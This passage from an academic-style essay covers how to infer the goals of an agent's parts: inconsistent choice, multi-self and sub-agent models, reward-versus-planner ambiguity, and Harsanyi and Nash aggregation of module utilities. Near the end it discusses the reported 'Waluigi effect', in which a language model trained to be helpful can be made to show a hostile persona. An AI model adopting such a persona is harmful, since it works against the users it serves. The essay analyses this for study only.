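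A circuit with only one sensor and one output would be much harder to test. If the experimenters cut its output, signalling and staying silent would lead to the same blood sugar. A circuit whose utility depended only on blood sugar being normal would be indifferent between them, so either response would be consistent with that utility function. If they clamped its sensor at normal, the circuit could not detect falling blood sugar, so it would stay silent even if it had that utility function. We would then have little reason to credit the circuit with anything beyond the rule "signal when the reading is low".

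How we interpret the experiments also depends on where we draw the circuit's boundary. Clamping the sensor gives the circuit false information if the sensor is outside the boundary, but if it is inside, clamping damages the circuit and we learn how a damaged circuit behaves. Similarly, cutting the nerve that carries the feeding signal changes the circuit's surroundings if the nerve is outside, but removes one of the circuit's options if it is inside. Two researchers who draw the boundary in different places could therefore agree about every recording and still disagree about the circuit's goal.

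Even a goal of "normal blood sugar" could mean several things. Suppose the normal level is 5 units and blood sugar has been at 4 for an hour. If the circuit's goal is a level of 5 at every moment, it will bring the level back to 5 and stop. If the goal is a daily average of 5, it will raise the level above 5 for a while. The circuit might instead regulate sugar only as a means of giving the animal's cells enough energy. Experimenters could test this by supplying the cells with another fuel and seeing whether the circuit still responded to low sugar. Each experiment can rule out only the goals that someone has thought to compare.

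### One diner's choices and several sub-agents

When we want to find sub-agents inside a person, we usually see only what the whole person does. Suppose a diner makes these choices:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| Chicken, steak | Chicken |
| Steak, frog's legs | Steak |
| Chicken, frog's legs | Chicken |
| Chicken, steak, frog's legs | Steak |

The first and last choices come from an example that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957. No single ranking fits all four choices, because the first requires chicken to rank above steak and the last requires the opposite. But a ranking with chicken first, steak second and frog's legs last accounts for the choices from the three short menus, and any ranking with steak at the top accounts for the choice from the long menu. So we could say that the diner has two sub-agents, and that the one who prefers steak takes over when all three dishes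 are available.

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, prove that an explanation of this kind is always available, because N − 1 rankings are enough to account for any pattern of choices among N options. For example, ten options can form 1,013 menus of two or more, and nine rankings can account for any set of choices from all of them.

To prove this, we pick an option that the chooser doesn't take from the full menu, such as the frog's legs. For each other option, we write a ranking that puts it first and frog's legs second. Whenever the diner chooses chicken or steak, the ranking with that dish first explains his choice. He can choose frog's legs only when some other dish is missing from the menu, and the ranking with the missing dish first then makes frog's legs the best one available.

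For our diner, this method gives one ranking of chicken, frog's legs, steak and another of steak, frog's legs, chicken. These fit his four choices as well as the rankings we started with, even though each places frog's legs above a dish that he prefers to it. His choices also fit a ranking of frog's legs, chicken, steak paired with one of steak, chicken, frog's legs. One ranking must have steak at the top, to account for the long menu, but the other can start with either chicken or frog's legs. So even if we knew that he had exactly two sub-agents, we couldn't work out the second one's favourite dish from his choices.

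Kalai and colleagues propose finding the smallest number of rankings that can account for a chooser's behaviour, and consider the explanation less meaningful the more rankings it needs. A small number can be informative because, as the number of options N grows, the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks towards zero. A part whose choices among twenty options fitted two rankings would be unusually orderly.

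But the smallest number of rankings needed to explain someone's choices may not match the number of motives behind them. Suppose someone always takes the second-largest slice of cake, so as not to look greedy. If the slices come in eight sizes, it takes three rankings to explain her choices, though two motives, a liking for cake and a wish to be polite, can also explain them. For a voter who picks the middle candidate whenever an odd number are standing, it takes more than 40 rankings if the field is 100. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposite rankings, which he tries to balance in every choice, might explain his choices better. Their method can't detect such a balance, because it assumes that a single ranking governs each choice.

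The diner might also have no sub-agents. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that a menu can carry information about the dishes on it. Perhaps a restaurant that serves frog's legs is likely to have a good cook, and so to serve good steak. The diner could then have one utility function that ranks good steak above chicken and chicken above bad steak, and use the menu to guess how good the steak would be.

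A single evaluator could produce the same pattern without learning anything from the menu. The woman who adjusted her scores to the range of gambles on offer chose B over A, but chose A when C was also available. The same method would lead her to choose either A or B over C in a pairwise choice. Her choices match the diner's, with B in place of chicken and A in place of steak.

### Sub-agents that compromise

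Sub-agents might share control of each choice instead of taking turns. Green and Hojman's *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement* (2007) explains inconsistent choices as compromises among conflicting rankings that a person holds at the same time.

Suppose that one of the diner's sub-agents has 60% of the influence and ranks chicken first, steak second and frog's legs last. The other has 40% and ranks steak first, frog's legs second and chicken last. They settle each choice by a Borda count, in which the lowest-ranked dish on the menu gets no points and every place above that is worth one more. After we weight the points by influence, the totals are:

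| Menu | Chicken | Steak | Frog's legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, steak | 0.6 | 0.4 | not available |
| Steak, frog's legs | not available | 1.0 | 0 |
| Chicken, frog's legs | 0.6 | not available | 0.4 |
| All three | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Each time, the diner chose the dish with the most points. Steak wins on the long menu because no sub-agent ranks it last, whereas one ranks chicken last.

Green and Hojman (2015), in *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*, extend this to a large family of rules for combining rankings. These rules treat all options alike, and a winning option never loses merely because weight shifts to a ranking that places it higher. Green and Hojman prove that almost any of these rules can produce any pattern of choices, given suitable rankings and weights. According to their earlier paper, a person's choices generally don't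 determine a unique set of rankings.

Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that even if researchers commit to a fully specified rule in advance, the theory typically has no testable implications unless they also limit the number of selves. Ambrus and Rozen find a linear relationship between the number of selves and the range of choices that a rule is guaranteed to explain. They conclude that researchers need reliable information about how many selves there are.

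### Choices that some models exclude

Limiting the number of sub-agents rules out some patterns of choice. Green and Hojman report that in their model, two sub-agents can't produce a cycle among three options, such as choosing chicken over steak, steak over frog's legs, and frog's legs over chicken. When only two dishes are available, the sub-agent with more influence always determines the choice. All the pairwise choices therefore follow that sub-agent's ranking, which can't contain a cycle.

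Three sub-agents with equal influence can produce this cycle. Suppose their rankings are:

- chicken, steak, frog's legs
- steak, frog's legs, chicken
- frog's legs, chicken, steak

Two of the three sub-agents prefer chicken to steak, two prefer steak to frog's legs, and two prefer frog's legs to chicken. So evidence of a cycle could count against two sub-agents, but only if we had ruled out a third.

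Manzini and Mariotti (2005), in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, cite an experiment in which 64% of people showed at least one cycle in their choices among three options. They also cite a study of gray jays, which could fetch one raisin from a 28 cm tube, two from a 42 cm tube, or three from a 56 cm tube. All the jays preferred one raisin to two and two to three, but none preferred one to three. A quarter of them were consistently intransitive. If this was more than noise, it is evidence against modelling those birds as two sub-agents with fixed influence.

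Manzini and Mariotti explain cycles by supposing that the chooser eliminates options using several criteria in a fixed order. For example, a jay might first reject any option that offers at least two raisins fewer than another, and then take the nearest remaining option. It would choose one raisin over two and two over three, because the options in each pair differ by only one raisin and the smaller reward is nearer, but it would choose three over one because they differ by two.

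This model cannot produce the diner's choices, however many criteria we allow. He chooses chicken when the only alternative is steak, so the first criterion that distinguishes the two must favour chicken. The same is true of chicken and frog's legs. When all three dishes are available, steak and frog's legs will each be eliminated before any criterion can favour them over chicken. He would therefore choose chicken from the long menu, but he chose steak.

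Fixed-order criteria therefore allow the jays' cycle but exclude the diner's choices, while two sub-agents using a Borda count do the reverse. Manzini and Mariotti prove that whenever someone's choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, they include at least one of these two patterns, a cycle or an option that beats each of the others separately but loses when they are all available.

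They also give an exact test for whether someone chooses by two criteria. First, if she takes the same option from each of two menus, she must also take it from the combined menu. Second, if she takes steak when the only other dish is fish, and still takes steak when many pizzas are added, she can't take fish when only some of those pizzas are added. The published version, *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007), gives a complete account of the choices that two or three criteria can produce.

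Passing such a test wouldn't show that the criteria are agents, since a jay that checks raisins and then distance could be a single agent following two rules. To infer parts from rankings or criteria, we need evidence besides the choices themselves. We might learn from anatomy how many brain systems contribute to a decision before we try to infer their rankings. Counting the interests that Ainslie describes in advance would be harder, because they come and go with what a person wants. If two interests failed to explain her choices, we could easily propose a third.

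### Telling a goal from a mistake

The methods so far assume that a part pursues its goal sensibly, or that sub-agents combine their rankings by an orderly rule. But a part could also make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann studied how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, and asked what behaviour reveals if we don't assume that people are rational.

A system can be modelled as a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the system's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour they produce together. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour.

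We could describe the blood-sugar circuit as wanting normal blood sugar and pursuing it competently. We could also say that it wants blood sugar to be as far from normal as possible, but is so incompetent that it always takes the worst action available for that goal. Or we could say that it wants nothing and just follows a rule. If we specify the planner fully in each case, all three accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, including when experimenters clamp the sensor or cut the output. The experiments distinguished between the circuit's possible goals only because we assumed that it would pursue its goal competently.

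Choosing the simplest account of a part's behaviour barely helps to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. Reversing both makes the program only slightly longer, so an account with the opposite goal and a planner that is very bad at achieving it is almost as simple as the original.

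Simplicity may even favour the trivial account, on which a system wants to do whatever it does. Every account must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and the trivial account needs little more. Suppose the shortest description of a woman's behaviour takes 1,000 binary digits, the trivial account takes 1,010, and a sensible account of her goals and biases takes 1,030. If each extra digit halves an account's starting probability, the sensible account starts about a million times less probable than the trivial one. Further observation can't change this ratio, because both accounts predict everything she does.

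Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much longer than the trivial one. They argue that human biases are complicated. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to include such details. But for a program that plays a simple game perfectly, "find the winning move" might be the shortest account. Length also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language that expressed the sensible account in a single digit. The problem of reversed goals is harder to avoid, because reversing them takes very little extra code in any ordinary language.

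The rival accounts make the same predictions about a part's behaviour, so someone who only wants to predict that behaviour doesn't need to choose between them. The choice matters if we want to know which goal the part has or to decide whether it is working well.

People judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a reasonable attempt to achieve them. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone. When a chess player gives away her queen for nothing, onlookers assume that she wanted to win and made a mistake, and she will probably say so too. Even for people, these assumptions don't settle every case. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and some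 changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

We have much less evidence for a part. A group of neurons can't tell us that it meant to do something else, and researchers may disagree about what it does when it is working normally. If the dopamine system's job is to estimate rewards for the whole person, then addiction probably means that its estimates have gone wrong. But in the bargaining game that Ross suggests, the dopamine system maximises its own utility by suppressing the serotonin circuits, so the same activity may be a success. To choose between these accounts, we have to know what the system normally does, which is part of what we hoped to learn by finding its utility function.

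We could try to answer the question by asking what natural selection favoured the part for doing. This would help with the blood-sugar circuit, which presumably evolved because it kept blood sugar steady. It helps less when selection on the part and selection on the whole favour different things. If a gene copy inherited from its father makes an animal take extra milk, leaving less for its siblings, whether the copy is working properly depends on whose reproduction we count. Even when we know what selection favoured, the part may pursue something else, as with the taste for diet drinks.

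An experiment that changes a part's behaviour can raise the same difficulty. Suppose a drug makes the blood-sugar circuit start a meal at a level that used to be high enough not to trigger one. The drug may have raised the circuit's target, which the circuit now pursues successfully, or it may have left the target alone and prevented the circuit from pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar ambiguity in people who are being manipulated, whose new behaviour could reflect new goals or the overriding of old ones. The ambiguity also affects Levin's idea of changing a tissue's setpoint. If the cells then build a new shape, and find another way to build it when something blocks them, the natural conclusion that their goal has changed again assumes that the cells are competent.

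Looking inside the part may help. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat hers, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he would win. Her call fits both goals, though they are opposites. If we could read the procedure she followed, we could see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose.

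This works only if we know what the quantities in her procedure stand for. A variable called "chance of winning" in a program may measure something else, and brain cells have no labels at all. If a cell in the blood-sugar circuit fires whenever the animal is short of sugar, its activity could represent the sugar level or the sensor's reading, or it could be a command to eat.

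## Whether the utilities of parts can be compared and combined

Even if we knew the utility function of every part of an animal, we still couldn't say what the animal would do. Suppose it has a food module and a water module, and it can go left, go right or stay where it is:

| Option | Food module | Water module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Go right | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Stay | 4 | 5 | 9 |

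If the animal takes the option with the highest sum, it stays, although neither module gives staying its highest value. If it follows the module with the highest single value, it goes right, because the water module gives that option a 7.

If we multiply the food module's numbers by 3, they become 18, 3 and 12. The module's preferences don't change, even over lotteries, because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. But the sums become 18, 10 and 17, so the animal goes left. Rescaling the food module can produce any of the three choices. The animal goes right if the multiplier is less than 2/3, stays if it is between 2/3 and 2.5, and goes left if it is more than 2.5.

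Following the loudest module is even less stable, because adding a constant to one module's numbers can also change the result. If we add 10 to the food module's original numbers, its value for going left becomes 16, the highest in the table. The sums would all rise by 10, so staying would still have the highest sum.

The claim that an animal maximises the sum of its modules' utilities therefore predicts nothing until someone specifies how many units on one module's scale equal one unit on another's.

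### What could fix the scale

One simple rule rescales each module's utilities so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. Staying then gets 0.6 from the food module and 0.71 from the water module. Its total of 1.31 is the highest, since going left and going right each get 1. But the scale depends on which options are available. Suppose the animal could also climb a tree, which the food module values at −14 and the water module at 3. The food module's rescaled values become 1 for going left, 0.75 for going right and 0.9 for staying, while the water module's values for these options don't change. Going right now has the highest total, 1.75 against 1.61 for staying, even though the tree has the lowest. The rule also assumes that both modules have the same amount at stake, which is unlikely if the animal has just eaten and is dying of thirst.

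A shared reward signal could put the modules' numbers in the same unit. Ainslie argued that selfish goals must compete for the common currency of reward. If both modules predict how much of that reward each action will bring, tripling the food module's numbers would make its predictions wrong. But the signal has to respond to both food and water, so something must already have determined how much reward a mouthful of each produces. When programmers give each module of a learning agent its own reward, they determine this by choosing the size of the rewards.

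We might instead measure something physical in each module. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, discuss a similar proposal for comparing people's well-being, which identifies pleasure with a natural property such as the firing rate of neurons. They object that the same physiological change could then never matter more in one situation than in another. In modules, firing rates may also reflect the type of cell rather than the animal's needs, for example if food neurons can fire 100 times a second and water neurons only 50. They also discuss counting the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, which gives more sensitive people more weight. By the same method, a module that distinguished twenty levels of thirst would have more influence than one that distinguished five levels of hunger.

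Reproductive fitness gives a scale that doesn't depend on how the modules work. Suppose each unit on the food module's scale adds 0.01 to the animal's expected number of offspring, and each unit on the water module's scale adds 0.02. Going left then adds 0.06, staying adds 0.14 and going right adds 0.15. Natural selection would favour an animal that went right. Its brain may not use this scale, though, and the calculation assumes that the benefits of food and water simply add up, which they often don't.

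### Harsanyi's theorem and its weights

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. He was thinking of a society and its citizens, but his proof doesn't require the members to be people. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets out the conditions compactly. The members and the group must all have preferences over lotteries that fit expected utility theory. Then:

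- If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. Some weights may be negative.
- If the group also finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does, no weight is negative.
- If the group also strictly prefers a lottery that is better for some members and worse for none, every weight is positive.
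- If, in addition, each member has a preference between some pair of lotteries about which all the others are indifferent, the weights are unique except that we can multiply them all by the same positive number.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the reasoning with two people sharing out fruit, but it applies equally to our animal. Suppose one path offers an even chance of finding both food and water or neither. Another offers an even chance of finding food alone or water alone. A module that cares only about food has an even chance of getting it on either path, as does the water module with water. Both modules are indifferent between the paths, so the animal must be too. If finding neither has a utility of 0 for the animal and finding both has a utility of 1, the first path has an expected utility of ½. The second must have the same expected utility, so the utilities of food alone and water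 alone must add up to 1.

The weights could be 0.3 and 0.7, or 0.6 and 0.4, since the modules' own preferences don't determine them. To find them, we would have to learn how the animal ranks food alone against various chances of finding both. Harsanyi's theorem therefore lets us work out the weights from the preferences of the whole, but we can't use it to predict those preferences from the parts.

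In the original example, if we found that the animal was indifferent between going left and right, we could calculate that the food module's numbers counted 1.4 times as much as the water module's. We still couldn't tell whether the food module had stronger desires or more influence. Since the unit of each scale is arbitrary, we could just as well multiply the food module's numbers by 1.4 and give both modules equal weight.

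Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem involves comparing one person's utility with another's. John Broome thought it assumed such comparisons, and Richard Jeffrey thought we could derive them from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reject both views. They say the theorem adds up each person's contribution to the value of the whole outcome, and that adding one person's good directly to another's would be like adding a length to a mass.

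For people, a moral principle could help fix the weights. If their well-being is comparable, we can require that two outcomes are equally good when they differ only in which person has which level of well-being. This principle is hard to apply to modules, because it is unclear what it would mean for the food module to be as well off as the water module. There is also no reason to expect natural selection to favor them equally.

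Utilities derived from lotteries also may not measure how well off anyone is, an objection Amartya Sen raised to Harsanyi's argument. Suppose the utility of each of two modules is the square root of the supplies it receives. Giving each module 50 units yields a total utility of 14.1, while giving one module 100 units and the other nothing yields 10. Adding the utilities turns the modules' reluctance to gamble into the animal's preference for meeting both needs equally, even though the total supply is the same.

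The conditions can also fail, for example if the animal will die unless it finds both food and water. The first path then gives it an even chance of survival, and the second means certain death. Each module is still indifferent, because on either path there is an even chance that its need will be met. An animal that preferred to survive would take the first path and violate the first condition. That condition is a strong assumption about parts that each track one need, because they don't register whether the other needs are met at the same time. It seems reasonable for a society whose members can each judge their own whole lives.

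Small violations of the conditions would matter less, because a group that nearly satisfies them has a utility function close to a weighted sum, as Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*. Roughly, if the group's utility differs by at most some amount between any two lotteries that every member is indifferent between, some weighted sum comes within half that amount of the group's utility. The violation in our example is large. With survival at 1 and death at 0, the two paths differ by 0.5. The closest weighted sum gives 0.75 for finding both, 0.25 for finding either alone and −0.25 for finding neither, so it is wrong by 0.25 in every case.

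### Bargaining without a common scale

Nash bargaining, which Ross suggested for conflicts inside a person, doesn't require the modules' numbers to be in the same unit. It selects the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement (the disagreement point). If both modules would get 0 without an agreement, the products are 0 for going left, 7 for going right and 20 for staying, so the animal stays. Multiplying the food module's numbers by 3 triples every product, so the animal still stays. Adding a constant to the food module's numbers raises its disagreement value by the same amount and leaves the gains unchanged.

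The disagreement point, however, can change everything:

| Food and water values without an agreement | Go left | Go right | Stay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 6 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 7 = 7 | 4 × 5 = 20 | Stay |
| −5 and 4 | water module refuses | 6 × 3 = 18 | 9 × 1 = 9 | Go right |
| 3 and −10 | 3 × 10 = 30 | food module refuses | 1 × 15 = 15 | Go left |

The less a module would lose if bargaining broke down, the more the bargain favors it. This approach therefore replaces an unknown scale with an unknown disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails. Experiments might at least be able to identify that point. If researchers could block whatever combines the two modules' signals, they could see whether the animal froze, went back and forth or followed one module. They would still have to assume that this outcome influences the bargain the modules normally reach.

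An animal whose modules bargained in this way would also choose differently from one that maximised a weighted sum. Suppose it can't stay where it is, and both modules would get 0 without an agreement. The product of the modules' utilities is 0 if the animal goes left and 7 if it goes right. If it goes right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, the food module's expected utility is 3 and the water module's is 4.2, which gives the highest possible product, 12.6. The modules' agreement ranks this lottery above both of its outcomes, which no expected-utility function can do. If an animal kept going left and right in steady proportions, that would be some evidence for bargaining, though random errors can also produce a mixture.

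Doing without a common scale also has a drawback, because the outcome of the bargain would be the same even if the food module had a hundred times as much at stake in every option. That may be acceptable between a firm and a union that both have to consent, but in an animal it could mean treating mild hunger and severe thirst alike.

### Committees that need unanimous agreement

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that a system with incomplete preferences acts like a committee of parts that don't compromise, so it makes a change only if no part objects.

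Suppose an animal has one sub-agent that cares about shelter and another that cares about food nearby. They value three dens as follows:

| Den | Shelter member | Food member |
|---|---|---|
| A: sheltered | 3 | 2 |
| A−: like A, but slightly worse in both respects | 2 | 1 |
| B: exposed, with plenty of food | 1 | 3 |

The committee will move from A− to A because both members gain. It won't move in either direction between A and B, or between A− and B, because one member would lose.

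No single utility function u can represent this. Since the animal moves from A− to A, u(A) must be greater than u(A−). Since it won't move either way between A and B, u(A) must equal u(B), or it would move to whichever was higher. It won't move either way between A− and B, so u(A−) must also equal u(B). But then u(A) would equal u(A−), which contradicts the first step. An animal that was indifferent between A and B would move from A− to B, because it would prefer B to anything worse than A.

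Where such an animal ends up depends on where it starts. From A− it can reach A, but if it starts in B it stays there. Wentworth thinks this path dependence is common in real systems. In a financial market, for instance, traders refuse deals that would make them worse off, so they never agree to redistribute their wealth. The market's total holdings then depend on how wealth came to be distributed, even if prices are the same. Economists say such a market has no representative agent, meaning no single utility function describes it.

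His other example is someone who prefers New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Her preferences become consistent if we count New York after Washington and New York after Philadelphia as two options. She can't move directly from one to the other, so her choices can't reveal a preference between them.

*Why Subagents?* uses a mathematical fact about incomplete rankings to show that some committee can reproduce any preferences without cycles, as long as the number of options is finite. The smallest number of members that can do so is called the order dimension. It is two for our dens, with one member ranking them A, A−, B and the other B, A, A−.

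That argument covers only certain outcomes. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok had already proved a version for lotteries in 2004. They kept transitivity, independence and a form of continuity from expected utility theory, but dropped completeness. They showed that a chooser meets these conditions exactly when there is a set of utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q if and only if the expected value of u under p is at least as high as under q, for every u in the set.

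If the set needs only one function, this is ordinary expected utility. If it needs more, one option can be preferred to another only if no function ranks it lower.

The theorem doesn't determine how many members there are. We could add a third member to our committee whose utilities are the averages of the other two members' utilities (2.5 for A, 1.5 for A− and 2 for B). It would never change a decision, because it would accept every lottery that the other two both accept. There might also be no members, since a single chooser who hadn't judged how much food a given amount of shelter was worth could refuse exactly the same moves.

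A reader of Wentworth's post made a related objection, that people who say the mind has subagents usually mean something more substantial than incomplete preferences. Wentworth replied that how a system behaves and how it is built are separate questions, but he conjectured that subagent-like behaviour rarely evolves without actual subagents. He reasoned that if a brain isn't made of subagents, most mutations would give it some cyclic preferences, which waste resources. This is plausible, but it depends on how brains respond to mutations, which he didn't investigate.

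Unanimity also seems a poor rule for most animal behavior. In the food and water example, switching from any option to another makes one module worse off. A committee would therefore leave the animal where it was, however thirsty it became, as long as moving lowered the food module's utility at all.

### Whether the committee would last

Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that the members of such a committee can all do better by making deals in advance, and that these deals will turn the committee into a single utility maximiser.

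Suppose our animal is equally likely to start in A− or B. If it starts in A−, it can move to B, and if it starts in B, it can move to A. The committee refuses both moves, so on average the shelter member gets 1.5 and the food member gets 2. If the members agreed beforehand to accept both moves, the animal would be equally likely to end in B or A, and the averages would rise to 2 and 2.5. The animal would be as likely to live in B as before, but otherwise it would live in A instead of A−.

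This deal can fail if one move comes up more often than the other. If the animal starts in B 80% of the time, accepting both moves lowers the food member's average from 2.6 to 2.2. *Why Not Subagents?* solves this by making the deal partly random. Suppose the shelter member always gives up its veto over moves from A− to B, while the food member has a one-in-four chance of losing its veto over moves from B to A, decided by a draw at the outset. The animal ends in B 80% of the time and in A 20% of the time, and each member gains 0.2 on average.

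The members have a reason to keep making deals until no three options are related the way A, A− and B are. The post shows that a single utility function then describes the committee.

The post presents this as an informal argument and lists several gaps. If the members disagree about which moves will become available, there may be no odds that both would accept. They plan ahead when making the deal but not when accepting or refusing a move, which makes more sense if a designer or natural selection sets up the deal for them. An option's value may also change with time, for example because fewer chances remain to exchange it for something better.

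The deal would also be hard to enforce, because once the animal is in B, the food member would do better to break it and stay there. Traders can take one another to court, but parts of a brain would need something that could override a veto. Natural selection might build a brain without the veto, but then the members wouldn't have made a deal. The gain also doesn't require the animal's preferences to become complete, since the animal could follow a plan to accept both moves without acquiring a general preference between A and B.

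Even if the deals work, they don't determine which utility function the committee ends up with. When the animal starts in B 80% of the time, both members gain if the food member's chance of losing its veto is between 1/8 and 1/2. The shelter member prefers 1/2 and the food member prefers 1/8. The post leaves this as a bargaining problem, so we again need a disagreement point or some other way to weigh one member's gains against the other's.

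### Parts as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) describes agents composed of smaller agents, which may themselves be composed of agents. Each agent is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the next word that a language model might write. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. With natural logarithms, an outcome given a 90% probability has a utility of −0.11, and one given 1% has a utility of −4.61. Lee, Kondor and Ngo chose this measure because engineers usually train language models to give a high log-probability to the text that actually comes next.

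Logarithmic pooling combines agents by taking a weighted sum of their utilities and turning it back into probabilities that add up to 1.

It gives our modules' numbers a definite unit. If we convert the food module's 6, 1 and 4 into probabilities in the same way, the module would go left about 88% of the time if it controlled the animal alone. With its numbers tripled, it would go left 99.8% of the time. Tripling produces a different agent, which chooses more reliably. But a module could choose reliably in matters of little importance, as a reflex does, so reliability is a doubtful measure of how much is at stake. We also still need a way to set the weights in the pool.

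On Lee and colleagues' definition, an agent benefits from joining a group if its average utility under the group's distribution P is at least as high as under its own distribution Pᵢ. In symbols, the welfare gap must not be negative:

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

When there are only two possible outcomes, two different agents provably can't combine so that one gains and neither loses. Suppose one agent gives going left a probability of 90% and the other gives it 60%. Any pool of the two gives it a probability between 60% and 90%. Each agent gains only if the pooled probability is higher than its own, so the first agent loses.

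With three or more outcomes, every member can gain. Suppose two agents both give outcome Z a probability of 90%. One gives X 9% and Y 1%, and the other gives X 1% and Y 9%. With equal weights, the pool gives Z 93.75% and X and Y 3.125% each. Each agent's average utility rises from −0.358 to −0.318 because the pool makes Z, which both agents consider the most likely outcome, even more likely.

If we averaged the two agents' probabilities instead, Z would stay at 90%, X and Y would get 5% each, and each agent's average utility would fall to −0.445. Lee and colleagues prove that this kind of averaging can never make one member better off without making another worse off. They compare it to picking a dictator at random, which is bad for everyone whose preferences are very different from the dictator's. Even with logarithmic pooling, some sets of agents can't all gain, whatever the weights.

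These results depend on comparing what an agent gets in the group with what it would get if it had sole control, which is a demanding standard. If we pool the food and water modules with equal weights, the food module's average value falls from 5.7 to 3.2 and the water module's from 6.8 to 5.1, so neither benefits. But both do better than they would if the other module had sole control, when the food module would get only 1.4 and the water module 0.6. The comparison with sole control is irrelevant for a module that could never have controlled the animal alone, because that module loses nothing by joining.

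We also can't tell from the model how many parts a system has. Lee and colleagues prove that we can split any agent into any number of different sub-agents that combine to give the original. An agent may also benefit from joining a group while one of its own sub-agents loses. For instance, a person might gain from joining a hard-working team even though her desire to sleep is less satisfied. So whether an arrangement benefits all the parts can depend on how finely we divide the system.

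The paper applies this mathematics to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful reportedly makes it easier to elicit a hostile persona. If we give more weight to a helpful component but keep the model's overall behaviour almost the same, changes to the other components' weights must cancel the increase. So if the components that partly agree with the helpful one don't lose weight, a component that opposes it must gain some. Much of this result follows from the requirement that behaviour barely changes. Lee and colleagues say that their components needn't correspond to any persona or circuit identifiable in a trained network.

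Another problem is that log P(outcome) may not represent a goal. A weather forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance doesn't necessarily want it to rain. Lee and colleagues draw on active inference, a theory on which an agent predicts the outcomes it aims to bring about. The theory fits a language model somewhat better than a forecaster, because the model generates text by writing words it gives high probabilities. But those probabilities could describe only the model's habits, not a goal.

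Training and the welfare gap also use the score differently. In training, the text is fixed and the network improves its score by adjusting its probabilities, so if Z follows 90% of the time, the best forecast gives it 90%. The welfare gap holds an agent's probabilities fixed and scores outcomes against them, so the agent that gives Z 90% would be best off if Z always happened, with a utility of −0.11. Yet when it acts alone, it produces Z only 90% of the time and averages −0.358, so it isn't maximising the utility that the model assigns to it.

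Kenton and colleagues' test could help distinguish predicting Z from pursuing it. If researchers changed the effects of a network's outputs and the network learned to choose the outputs that now led to Z, Z would be a much better candidate for its goal.
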